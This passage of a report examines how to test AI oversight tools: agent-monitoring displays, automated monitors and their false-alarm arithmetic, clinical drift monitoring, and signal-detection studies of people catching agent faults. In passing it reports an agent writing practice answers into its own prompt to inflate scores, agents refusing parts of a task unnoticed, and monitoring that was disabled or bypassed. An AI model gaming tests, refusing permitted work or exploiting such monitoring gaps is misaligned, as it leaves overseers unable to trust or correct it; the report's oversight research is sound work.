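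Zhao and colleagues didn't test steering by people, which they list as future work. They tested an automated manager, an AI model that checks an agent's files and alerts it to anything missing. Agents of four sizes each did 50 runs of a task that required 15 files. After one check, the share of completed runs rose from 10% to 26% for the smallest agent, from 54% to 70% for the second smallest, from 44% to 78% for the second largest and from 92% to 98% for the largest.

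These gains are hard to interpret. The manager stepped in only when a run was incomplete, so the completion rate couldn't fall. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that simply got a second try, and the scoring program checked only that the files existed. The experiment also can't show whether a person would spot the same problem or find the right control.

### Recent tests of monitoring displays

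Researchers have given more attention to whether people can read such displays. *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that draws a research agent's subtasks as boxes, with arrows to the subtasks that depend on them. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) introduces a display for people who write a chatbot's instructions. Like its forerunner, TalkTuner, the display shows readings from inside the model. Before anyone talks to the chatbot, a circular chart shows how strongly it is likely to express each of 16 traits, such as empathy or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

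| Display | Participants | What changed | What didn't change, or nobody measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | 8, each using it and an existing dashboard | Time per question fell from 145 to 90 seconds; correct answers rose from 80% to 93%; reported effort and frustration fell | Nobody measured steering by people |
| Graph of Trace | 5 experts, 7 research projects | Usability rating was 4.29 out of 5, against 2.51 for raw logs and code | Nobody measured readers' speed or errors |
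| Neural Transparency | 80, randomly assigned to see the chart or not | Trust in the chatbot was 5.60 out of 7 with the chart and 5.13 without | No clear difference in revisions to the instructions, messages sent, the final chatbots' traits, satisfaction, or confidence in predicting unintended behaviour |
| TalkTuner | 19, each using three versions | People were more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chatbot | Nobody measured whether people read it correctly |

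The AgentGUI study comes closest to Heer and colleagues' method. Each participant answered about 14 questions on one agent's run in AgentGUI and about 14 on a different run in the other dashboard. The questions covered, for example, which files the agent wrote and how it spent its time. Half the participants started with AgentGUI.

The statistical test suits a group as small as eight people. If the choice of interface made no difference, the two interface labels on any participant's times would be interchangeable. Eight people give 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the labels. The average difference in time is at least as large as the observed one in six of these, so p = 6/256, or about 0.023. For questions about how the agent spent its time, it is as large in only two, the lowest possible number, which means that all eight people were faster with AgentGUI.

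The result for accuracy is less solid, because a single score of 50% pulled down the other dashboard's average. The quiz also told participants where to look, so the study measures guided lookup, which is useful to an overseer who already has a question. In one run, the agent broke its instructions by writing the answers to practice questions into its own prompt. It then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. A harder test of oversight would be to have people review that run without any quiz questions and count how many notice the violation.

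The experts in Graph of Trace used the agent to reproduce research in their own fields, so the work was more realistic than a quiz. But the Magentic-UI studies suggest that people can like a display without reading it accurately. One of the seven ratings for raw logs is 0.8, which is below the scale's minimum of 1, so the comparison needs some caution. The largest graph, with 23 boxes, got only 2 out of 5 for both usability and ease of interpretation. Size may not be the reason, since a graph with 21 boxes got 4 and 5.

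Karny and colleagues' experiment is the largest of the four and has the most discouraging results. People who saw the chart found it very helpful and wanted to use it again, but they wrote about as many versions of their instructions as people who didn't see it (1.64 on average, against 1.58) and ended up with similar chatbots. The researchers suggest the task may have been too easy, since most reasonable instructions produce an acceptable emotional-support chatbot.

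Even the increase in trust is uncertain. The group that saw the chart already reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and trust changed by a similar amount in both groups. The researchers also compared the groups on seven survey outcomes. If the outcomes were independent and the chart had no effect, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one significant result.

More trust isn't always an improvement. One participant asked for honesty, saw in the chart that the chatbot wasn't prioritising it, and then received false information. An accurate display should have made that person trust the chatbot less.

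### Why internal readings need two tests

When a display shows something inside a model, testers need to know whether people read the display correctly and whether what they conclude is true. Suppose a chart labels each chatbot as sycophantic or not. The label is right for 70% of the chatbots, and people read it correctly 90% of the time, so a test of reading alone would give a score of 90%. But if the two kinds of error are independent, people end up with the right belief in only 66% of cases (63% where the label and their reading are both right, and 3% where the two errors cancel out).

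Karny and colleagues didn't test how well people read their chart. Participants predicted their chatbots' traits before the chart appeared, and these predictions differed significantly from the model's readings on 11 of 15 traits. The researchers conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. That may well be right, but the comparison can't show whether the people or the readings were wrong.

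Researchers could test whether people can read the display by showing them charts with known values and asking which of two chatbots is more sycophantic. They should include a bar chart for comparison. Karny and colleagues chose a circular chart partly to avoid drawing attention to whichever trait is at the top of a list, but readers then have to compare wedges that point in different directions.

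To check the readings, the researchers had another AI model write instructions that called for each trait at five levels. The readings followed the requested level closely for some traits, including toxicity, but only weakly for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't compare the readings with what the chatbots then said to people.

It also matters whether a reading is meant to describe the user or the model's view of the user. TalkTuner's readings were 94% to 98% correct on artificial conversations. With the study's participants, they matched people's actual age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns of conversation. But one man saw that the model had taken him for a woman and was suggesting dresses. Although the reading got his gender wrong, it correctly showed the model's assumption, which an overseer needs to know to understand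 why the model gave that answer.

To check whether the display's readings reflect something that affects the model's answers, testers can change the model's internal state and see whether the answers change to match. Chen and colleagues tested their controls this way, but the controls used different measurements of the model's state from those on the display. When they repeated the test with the display's own measurements, it succeeded 80% to 93% of the time. So the readings seem to reflect something that affects the answers, though imperfectly.

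### How researchers evaluated earlier tools

Weak evaluation was common before displays for AI agents existed. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) examined 52 papers on visual tools that help experts understand and improve machine-learning models. All 52 included a case study, in which an expert or the paper's own authors worked through an example, and about two thirds collected users' opinions. Only eight measured how well people performed, and 19 described or measured the effect of a user's action on a model.

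The last number is low for tools meant to improve models. A case study can show that a tool helped once, but not that it usually helps. The researchers also found that several teams evaluated a tool with the same few experts who had advised on its design. Many used well-known datasets, and finding a familiar pattern in those is a fairly easy test.

Some of the charts could also mislead people who read them correctly. In Stanford HAI's *Shortcomings of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023), Hullman warns that a popular method for drawing scatter plots shows clusters well but can suggest clusters that aren't in the data.

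Practice may have improved since then. Of six papers from 2026 that present or test displays of agents' work, three (those on Magentic-UI, HANSEL and AgentGUI) measured people's speed or accuracy, compared with eight out of 52 in Subramonyam and Hullman's count. But these six aren't a representative sample, so someone would have to repeat that count on recent papers to find out whether the field has changed.

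### Displays that encourage doubt

Most visual explanations of AI aim to increase trust. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, argue that this made sense when designers expected people to resist AI, but that many people now rely on it too much. They describe clinicians who trusted a program's predictions about cancer treatment even when its developers knew that some were wrong. The people who helped build the program liked its gallery of similar past patients, but wider audiences didn't use the gallery or see its value.

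Marai and colleagues conclude that someone who already trusts a system won't click through it for reasons to doubt it. They want designers to show a model's failures, its current limits and any decline since deployment without requiring a click or getting in the way of the work. In one existing design, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon shows how much data supports a recommendation, and a prediction from a simpler method appears beside the main one. Their article is a research agenda with no user study, so it doesn't show whether such designs work.

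Testers would need to check whether the warning makes people doubt the predictions that are actually wrong. Suppose a clinician sees 100 predictions, 20 of them wrong. Without a warning, she accepts 90, including 15 of the wrong ones. With a warning, she accepts 80. If the ten extra rejections are all wrong predictions, the warning has cut the number of wrong predictions she accepts from 15 to 5. If she instead rejects ten at random from those she used to accept, she will catch only one or two more wrong predictions and reject eight or nine correct ones.

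## Is the computation behind the display correct and fast enough?

Suppose a chart shows the refund overseer what share of the agent's decisions are faulty. She correctly reads 0.5% and moves on. Whether she should move on depends on the program that counted the faults. That program belongs to the algorithm layer of Munzner's model.

Munzner's tests of speed, memory use and whether images match are mostly enough for a program that draws lines from a table of measurements. But oversight interfaces now also rely on programs that make judgements. An automated monitor flags cases, an AI model summarizes long traces, an AI judge scores outputs, and a drift statistic reduces thousands of results to one warning. Each can run quickly and still be wrong, in which case even a correctly drawn chart will show the wrong result.

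### Defining a good result before computing one

Meulemans argues that Munzner's model gives algorithms too little weight, because algorithms determine much that the encoding doesn't specify. For example, choosing to draw a network as dots and lines doesn't specify where the dots go. Researchers can't measure how close the algorithm came to a good arrangement unless someone has defined one. When people struggle with the drawing, researchers may reject a sound encoding because of a poor arrangement.

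Meulemans therefore adds a step between encoding and algorithm, in which designers write down what makes a result good and turn it into constraints and measures. Testers can then check separately whether the measure predicts how well people do with the display (its "adequacy") and how well the algorithm scores on the measure.

One tool displays several networks as grids of cells and looks for a single row order that reveals clusters in all of them. It in effect added the grids together and found a good order for the sum, but later researchers showed that such an order isn't necessarily good for the separate grids. A speed test would not have exposed this problem, because the tool found an order for the sum efficiently.

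The paper is a theoretical argument illustrated with existing work, and it doesn't test whether the extra step leads to better tools. It also focuses on algorithms that arrange a display, while monitors mostly choose what to display. But Meulemans says the same concerns apply wherever algorithms make decisions that affect the result. They seem to apply even more strongly to monitors, because an overseer may notice an ugly arrangement but can't notice a case that never reaches her screen.

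### 543 flags and 45 faults

Suppose 0.5% of the agent's 10,000 daily decisions are faulty before anyone rewords the returns policy. The shop buys a monitor that catches 90% of faulty decisions and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones.

- Of the 50 faulty decisions, it flags 45.
- Of the 9,950 sound decisions, it flags about 498.
- The overseer gets about 543 flags, of which 45, or 8%, are real.

Most flags are false because sound decisions outnumber faulty ones by 199 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the sound ones produces many false flags.

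The vendor could truthfully describe the same monitor in much more flattering terms. In a test on 100 faulty and 100 sound decisions, the monitor would raise 95 flags, and 95% of them would be real. The vendor could also report that the monitor classifies 95% of all the shop's decisions correctly. But a monitor that never flags anything would classify 99.5% of them correctly. In Meulemans's terms, accuracy is an inadequate measure here, because a useless monitor scores higher than a useful one.

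A better measure is how many faults the overseer can find in the time she has. She can check 160 cases in a shift. The table compares four monitors, assuming she picks which flags to check at random and makes no mistakes.

| Faults caught | Sound cases flagged | Flags a day | Real flags | Faults she finds in a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 543 | 45 (8%) | 13 |
| 100% | 5% | 548 | 50 (9%) | 15 |
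| 90% | 1% | 145 | 45 (31%) | 45 |
| 70% | 1% | 135 | 35 (26%) | 35 |

Raising the catch rate to 100% barely helps her. She finds far more faults with the monitor that catches 70%, because she has time to check everything it flags. Sensitive monitors can still be worth using. If each missed fault could kill someone, the organization should hire more overseers. A monitor could also get much of the same benefit by reliably ranking the most suspicious cases first.

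Even the original monitor is much better than none, since she would find less than one fault a day by checking 160 of the 10,000 decisions at random.

Then someone rewords the policy, and the agent starts wrongly refusing refunds to another 100 customers a day. If the monitor reads the same policy text, it may well make the same mistake and classify these refusals as correct. It would flag 5% of them, the same rate as when the agent handled these requests correctly. A chart of daily flags would stay flat at about 543 while the number of faulty decisions tripled.

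### How to test a monitor

The most direct test is to give the monitor cases with known answers and count its misses and false alarms separately. The cases should include faults that the agent and the monitor might both overlook, such as a misread policy.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a monitor catches 45 of 50 planted faults, its true catch rate could plausibly be between about 79% and 96%. If it flags five of 100 sound cases, its true false-alarm rate could be between about 2% and 11%, or roughly 200 to 1,100 false flags a day for the shop. Testers here need thousands of sound cases to predict the overseer's workload, though they often concentrate on collecting faults.

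Checking live flags can't replace this test, because it shows how many flags mark real faults but doesn't reveal the faults the monitor missed. In the original example, only five of the 9,457 unflagged decisions are faulty. An overseer who spent her whole shift checking a random sample of the unflagged decisions would find a faulty one about every 12 days.

### An experiment in which every faulty run was flagged

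Known faults can mislead testers who don't compare the results with a clean baseline. For example, in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) monitored an AI system that checks company accounts for unrecorded debts. Each of their 120 bundles of synthetic documents represented a fictional manufacturer and contained ten files, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements.

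They planted one error in each of 100 bundles of company documents. The errors were of five types, including wrong totals and dates out of sequence, and had four levels of difficulty. The system processed each of these bundles twice, once with the error and once without, and another 20 clean bundles once, for a total of 220 runs.

Some monitors applied fixed rules, and others used a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the average. The z-score monitors flagged a document if it was more than two standard deviations worse than the others in its run, or more than three for measures such as processing time. To compare whole runs, the researchers left the run in question out of the average and standard deviation, because an extreme run would otherwise inflate the standard deviation and reduce its own z-score.

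The comparisons within a run lacked that protection. Suppose nine documents take ten seconds each and the tenth takes 1,000 seconds. The slow document raises both the average and the standard deviation, so its z-score is only 2.85, and making the document slower would not raise it. With ten documents, no z-score calculated in this way can exceed 3. One efficiency monitor used 3 as its threshold within runs and raised none of the experiment's 10,453 flags. An overseer could easily take the absence of flags to mean that processing times were normal.

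The monitors flagged all 100 runs with planted errors. They also flagged all the clean runs, and the researchers couldn't use the flags to tell the two groups apart.

The system's own defects explain why. It treated every document as an invoice, so one rule-based monitor raised about 46 flags in every run, whatever the documents contained. Another part of the system was supposed to compare documents with each other but received none. The planted errors therefore left no distinctive sign in the records that the monitors read. Boston and colleagues expect a defect that affects only some inputs, such as long documents, to hide errors only in those inputs.

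Without the clean runs, a tester might have reported a 100% detection rate. Before planting many faults, testers should therefore plant a few obvious ones and check that the records change at all.

### Where the flags went

The researchers also tested rules that sorted flags by severity, sending "critical" ones to people and "marginal" ones to automated tracking.

| What the monitor found | Flags | Sent to |
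|---|---|---|
| Extracted data that didn't fit the document | 10,057 | Automated tracking |
| Other unusual documents within a run | 79 | Automated tracking |
| Unusual distribution of processing time | 74 | Automated tracking |
| Unusually incomplete data compared with other runs | 23 | People |
| Fewer documents processed than expected | 220 | People |

People would have had to examine 243 flags instead of 10,453, a 43-fold reduction. But 220 of the 243 came from a mistake in the simulator, which counted hidden files created by the Mac operating system and so set the expected number of documents per run to 20 instead of 10. Boston and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and point out that the reduction is even larger without those flags.

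Reducing the number of flags is only useful if the remaining ones are the right ones, and the experiment doesn't show that they were. Each monitor came with a suggested severity, and the rules used severity alone, so they forwarded everything from two monitors and nothing from the rest. Treating every document as an invoice was one of the system's two main defects, but the 10,057 flags it caused went to automated tracking. A simple alternative would be to group identical flags and show a person one entry with a count of 10,057.

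The experiment supports the claim that monitors can expose a badly connected system before they can detect errors in its work. The researchers draw a broader conclusion, that organisations should monitor early because the first thing they find will be the most important thing to fix. But the experiment used synthetic data, one audit procedure and one system with defects the researchers already knew about. Four of the five researchers work at Reins AI and the fifth at Veraitech, so they have a commercial interest in companies adopting this kind of monitoring.

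### Summaries and AI judges

Testers should compare an AI-written summary with the source log to check whether the log supports each claim in the summary and whether the summary mentions each important event in the log.

Suppose the shop tests 100 summaries containing 400 claims, and the logs support 388 of the claims, or 97%. In 40 of the 100 cases, the agent failed to open the customer's photograph of the damage, but only 22 summaries mention this failure. An overseer who reads one of the other 18 has no reason to look for the photograph. If the shop tested only the claims, it would miss these omissions and rate the summaries as excellent.

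Testers should compare summaries with records that the agent didn't write, where these exist. The AI company Anthropic ran a similar check on a model that classified sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in automatically recorded data. This is good evidence that the label is usually right when the model applies it, but it doesn't show how many sessions with code changes received another label.

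Testers should compare AI judges' verdicts with people's. Boston and colleagues cite research in which AI judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, but were influenced by the order of the answers and preferred longer ones. Testers can check for these biases by seeing whether the verdict changes when they swap the order or add words that don't change the content. They should also report agreement on faulty cases separately, because overall agreement can hide missed faults, just as a monitor's accuracy can.

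Boston and colleagues left AI judges out of their experiment so that the judges' inconsistency wouldn't affect the results. This made the experiment easier to interpret but less like the systems that companies use.

### How much agent activity people see

At the largest AI companies, automated monitors now decide almost everything that human reviewers see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish figures on how well they oversee their agents, and includes Anthropic's own. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (September 2026), about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August.

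One monitor there checks every action before it happens. It analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Another monitor reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week. Further automated review reduces these to about 50 for people to review.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, calculates what share of all activity this represents. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but it says that the second monitor flags one or two in a thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read about one in one to two million. From OpenAI's own reporting, the report calculates that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 runs of the company's internal coding agents were escalated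 for review. The companies count different things, so these figures can't show which oversees its agents better.

Reviewing 50 transcripts a week could be enough, even though it's a small share, if agents seldom misbehave and the filters work well. But the filters discard 99.95% of what the second monitor flags. If 200 of a week's flags were serious, people would see at most 50 of them, however good the filters were.

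There is little public evidence of how good they are. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the steps that summarise flagged transcripts and pass them to people. Apollo has tested monitors in both companies' coding products by planting faults in real agent runs. It recommends a similar test of the whole process, including the human reviewers, and has found no published example of one. Apollo has an interest in this recommendation because it does this kind of testing itself, but published tests of the whole process do seem to be missing.

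### When an empty screen means nothing

The percentages also leave out anything the monitors never read. An ai.rud.is analysis (2026) of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report notes that monitoring didn't cover all agent use and that there were simple ways to disable it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a more serious gap. A setting meant for internal use stopped the filters from blocking messages and also stopped the logging, so flagged messages never reached a reviewer, and anyone watching the usual display would have seen none of them. Anthropic later had an AI model read every human message from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams. Because these flags came from a model, they don't show how many people intended harm.

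Zero flags can mean that there were no faults, that the monitor missed them or that it wasn't running. Designers can display the number of cases checked and the time of the last check beside the number of flags. Organisations can also send a harmless known fault through the live system every hour and raise an alarm if no flag appears. This would reveal a disabled monitor within an hour, but not whether a working monitor catches subtler faults.

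### From event to screen, and from screen to action

An event can take far longer to appear on the screen than a program takes to draw a chart. According to Anthropic's account, cited in a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, an incident in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. In a milder case, described in a news story on Webull, Claude agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

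Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. An instantaneous monitor would therefore have saved at most 15 minutes of nearly three hours.

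Delays can also grow suddenly. If an incident raised 5,000 flags and reviewers still read only 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but a test on a quiet day can't show by how much. Testers could replay a recorded surge and measure the delay for the most serious flag.

### Clinical AI and answers that arrive late

A program can be tested against known answers only when someone has those answers, and in medicine they may take months to arrive or never arrive. Suppose 50 patients have a bleed in the brain and the head-CT program marks 45 of them. Doctors confirm those 45 within days. Two of the other five patients return later with worse symptoms, and the hospital never learns about the remaining three. The hospital first calculates that the program caught all 45 known bleeds, and later that it caught 45 of 47, or 96%, although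 the true figure is 90%.

Hospitals can instead monitor signs that don't require a diagnosis, such as changes in the images or in how often the program reports a finding. There is little research on how well this works. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 suitable studies of clinical AI after development, few of which directly monitored systems in live use.

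Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested such a service at two British hospital trusts. They fed it archived chest X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other, along with the output of two commercial AI programs. Results appeared on the dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an image arrived. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

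FAMOS looked for unusual X-rays by using an AI model to turn each image into a set of numbers, then calculating its distance from the average image. It flagged 78 of the 898 images, or 8.7%. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had quality problems, such as poor positioning, although their breakdown covers only 66 of the 78, or 85%.

We can learn almost nothing from the number of flags, because the researchers set the threshold just above the value that a tenth of the same images exceeded. The method would therefore have flagged slightly under 10% of them even if every image had been excellent. The researchers also don't report how many unflagged images had quality problems. A more useful test would fix the threshold on one set of images and then apply it to images from a faulty scanner.

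### How a drift statistic accumulates evidence

FAMOS tracked the AI programs' findings with a risk-adjusted cumulative sum. This method first estimates how likely a program is to report a finding, given the patient's age and sex. It then keeps a running total of the evidence that those odds have changed, for instance doubled.

Suppose the expected probability is 10%. Doubling the odds would raise it to about 18%. The total rises by ln(0.18/0.10), or about 0.60, when the program reports the finding, and falls by about 0.10 when it doesn't. If the odds haven't changed, the falls outweigh the rises because they are more frequent. If the odds have doubled, the total rises by about 0.03 per patient on average. A warning appears when the total crosses a limit.

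With a limit of 3, the warning would appear after roughly 100 patients. A hospital that scans 20 patients a day would wait about five days for it, even though each result reaches the dashboard in 20 seconds. Testers therefore need to measure the time from a real change to the warning as well as the time from image to screen.

FAMOS raised four warnings about the AI programs' findings at the first site, three for one program and one for the other. These are hard to interpret because the researchers set each limit to give a 5% chance of a false alarm and tracked every finding in both directions. If the programs had 40 findings between them, chance alone would produce about four warnings. Luis and colleagues acknowledge not correcting for this. They also didn't introduce a known change, so the study can't show how many real changes FAMOS would miss.

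FAMOS tracked how often doctors and radiographers accepted the AI programs' results. Four readers at each site reviewed 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions. Agreement didn't clearly change at the first site, but at the second it rose from about 71% to 83%, according to the researchers' model. Without correct diagnoses to compare against, nobody can tell whether the readers started to trust the program too much or learned when it was right.

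The acceptance rate also depends on how many findings the program lists in each result, because readers had to reject a result if they disagreed with any part of it. If a reader agrees with each finding 95% of the time, and the findings are independent, she will accept 77% of results that list five findings but 60% of those that list ten. A software update that adds findings could therefore lower the acceptance rate, and the drop could be mistaken for a loss of trust.

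The study shows that the service can run inside hospitals, which was its main aim. But the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's data too late to analyse the images or the programs' findings there. A hospital that waits six months for a diagnosis needs to keep its monitoring records for longer than that so it can check which warnings were right.

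## Do overseers catch failures when they use it?

An overseer can approve a faulty case even when she has the right data, reads the display correctly and receives every warning on time. To find out how often this happens, testers can give overseers a mix of faulty and sound cases and record which ones they flag. The results are easy to misread, because an overseer who flags more cases will catch more faults even if she is no better at telling faulty cases from sound ones.

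### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people recognise a signal from how readily they report one. In oversight, the signal is a faulty case. The hit rate is the share of faulty cases the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases she flags.

The theory assumes that each case gives her some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty cases give more evidence on average, but some sound cases look worse than some faulty ones. She flags a case when the evidence passes her threshold. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for sound cases and one for faulty cases, testers can calculate two numbers:

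- sensitivity: d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- criterion: c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the two curves, so an overseer who can't tell faulty cases from sound ones has a d' of 0. The criterion (c) is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. She needs a lot of evidence to flag a case if c is positive, and flags readily if it's negative.

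Suppose two overseers each review 1,000 cases, 50 of them faulty.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.68 | 1.90 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | 0.70 |
| Faults missed | 10 | 20 |
| Sound cases flagged | 190 | about 48 |

Overseer B is better than A at telling faulty cases from sound ones, but she misses twice as many faults. If she lowered her threshold until c was 0, she would catch 83% of faults and flag 17% of sound cases, so she would catch more faults than A with fewer false alarms. She may just need to know how serious a missed fault is, and probably doesn't need a better display or more practice at recognising faults.

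Currently, A catches ten more faults than B but raises about 142 more false alarms. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if a missed fault is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Overall accuracy, which is 93% for B and only 80% for A, doesn't show this tradeoff.

Testers can't calculate either number unless the test includes sound cases. They also need to adjust perfect scores, because z(100%) is infinite. A common fix is to subtract half a case, so that 20 hits out of 20 count as 19.5. With this fix, a perfect scorer's d' is about 0.85 higher on a test with 200 faults than on one with 20, only because the test is longer.

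### Displays that change the threshold

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to study AI advice. They showed sets of 16 words to 290 people in the UK and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group worked without AI. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation, one on its own, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

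People in all three groups with recommendations needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present than people working without AI did (their criterion was lower by between 0.19 and 0.34). The criterion of the group that explored evidence without a recommendation didn't clearly differ from that of the group without AI, but these people took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d' differed clearly between the groups.

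A shift of this size is easy to miss. If Overseer A's criterion fell by 0.2, her hit rate would rise from 80% to 85% and her false-alarm rate from 20% to 26%. In a test where half the cases are faulty, her accuracy would stay at about 80%.

The signal in this experiment was a theme in a word puzzle, not an AI fault, so the result can't show whether recommendations make overseers flag more faults or fewer. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of the puzzles, which is much less expertise than a radiologist has.

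*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to traces, but its overseers were five language models, so it is evidence about automated monitors. Each model checked restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke one. The researchers kept the recommendation and the customer reviews the same and varied only the trace, from none to a detailed account with a claim that the requirements had been verified.

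The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, whatever the trace. However, when the reviews didn't name the restaurants they described, the models rejected 39% of correct recommendations without a trace and 60% with the most detailed one. The criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58, meaning the models became more inclined to reject, while d', which measures how well they distinguished correct recommendations from incorrect ones, stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Qwen3-Next-80B's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. The two Claude models' rates rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

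In about 60% of the false alarms, the model's stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant a review was about. When the researchers added the restaurant's name to each review, this reason disappeared and false alarms fell sharply, though three of the models still rejected more correct recommendations as the traces grew more detailed. The review that exposed the error was always visible, so a test with errors that were harder to find might also have shown a loss of sensitivity.

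People may not respond to traces as models do. Detailed traces made some models more suspicious, whereas people using the redesigned Magentic-UI trace were more confident when they missed errors. An organisation that wants to know how a trace affects its human overseers has to test it on people.

### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me*, the October 2026 study of people overseeing a coding agent, used a fault in the agent's work as the signal. The 36 participants, mostly intermediate Python programmers, each completed two rounds of three short tasks. In each task, the agent wrote a function for software such as a gym's billing or timetable system. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. They also had to run automatic checks, and the researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

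Each round contained three kinds of code, in varying order:

- correct code, which passed the checks;
- a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the task's less obvious requirements;
- a visible failure, which failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem.

Participants readily identified the visible failures because they couldn't continue until the checks passed. The silent defects are a much better test of oversight, and participants fixed only 28 of 71 (39%).

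How often people fixed a defect depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes into one. The fix rate for silent defects also rose with experience, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

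The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident people are and how thoroughly they think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check, and effective oversight is whether they fix the defect. Participants often showed the first two kinds but did not fix the defect. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but much of this extra work could not have exposed the defect.

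| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In the billing task, for instance, entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Asking the agent to "check the code" might not reveal it.

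This breakdown is more useful to a designer than the 39%. A clearer display of test results could have helped with at most the five cases in which people misread the evidence. A list of untested requirements might have helped with many of the 34 cases in which people never tested the right thing. The study didn't try such a list, but testing one would be a sensible next experiment.

Participants' confidence ratings gave little warning of missed defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect. They saw their results after the first round, yet their average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

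Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. A manager might therefore learn something when an overseer reports checking less carefully than usual, but the overseers who call themselves careful aren't necessarily the best ones.

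Participants also spent longer on the defects they fixed than on those they didn't (an average of 10.8 minutes versus 5.8), although some of that time presumably went into the repair. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish hits from misses.

The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. They may have learned how to test the agent's code, or the results of the first round may have made them suspicious. One participant said that failing a task made them suspect a trap. The first round is probably a better guide to how people check an agent they have no particular reason to doubt.

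The study doesn't report how often participants wrongly suspected correct code, so nobody can calculate d' or c from it. Faults were also far more common than in most workplaces, appearing in two-thirds of the tasks.

### Why people miss rare faults

People miss more faults when faults are rare. Psychologists have studied this mostly by having people search for objects in images. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when a target appeared in about half the images and when it appeared in 1% to 30% of them, usually 2% to 5%.

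Rarity had no clear effect on sensitivity (Hedges' g = 0.13, 95% CI −0.11 to 0.37), but it raised the criterion by about 1.80 standard deviations, a very large shift. People could still tell targets from other objects, but they demanded much more evidence before reporting one. Overseer B, for example, catches only 60% of faults at a criterion of 0.70, but would catch 83% at a criterion of 0 with the same sensitivity.

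The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

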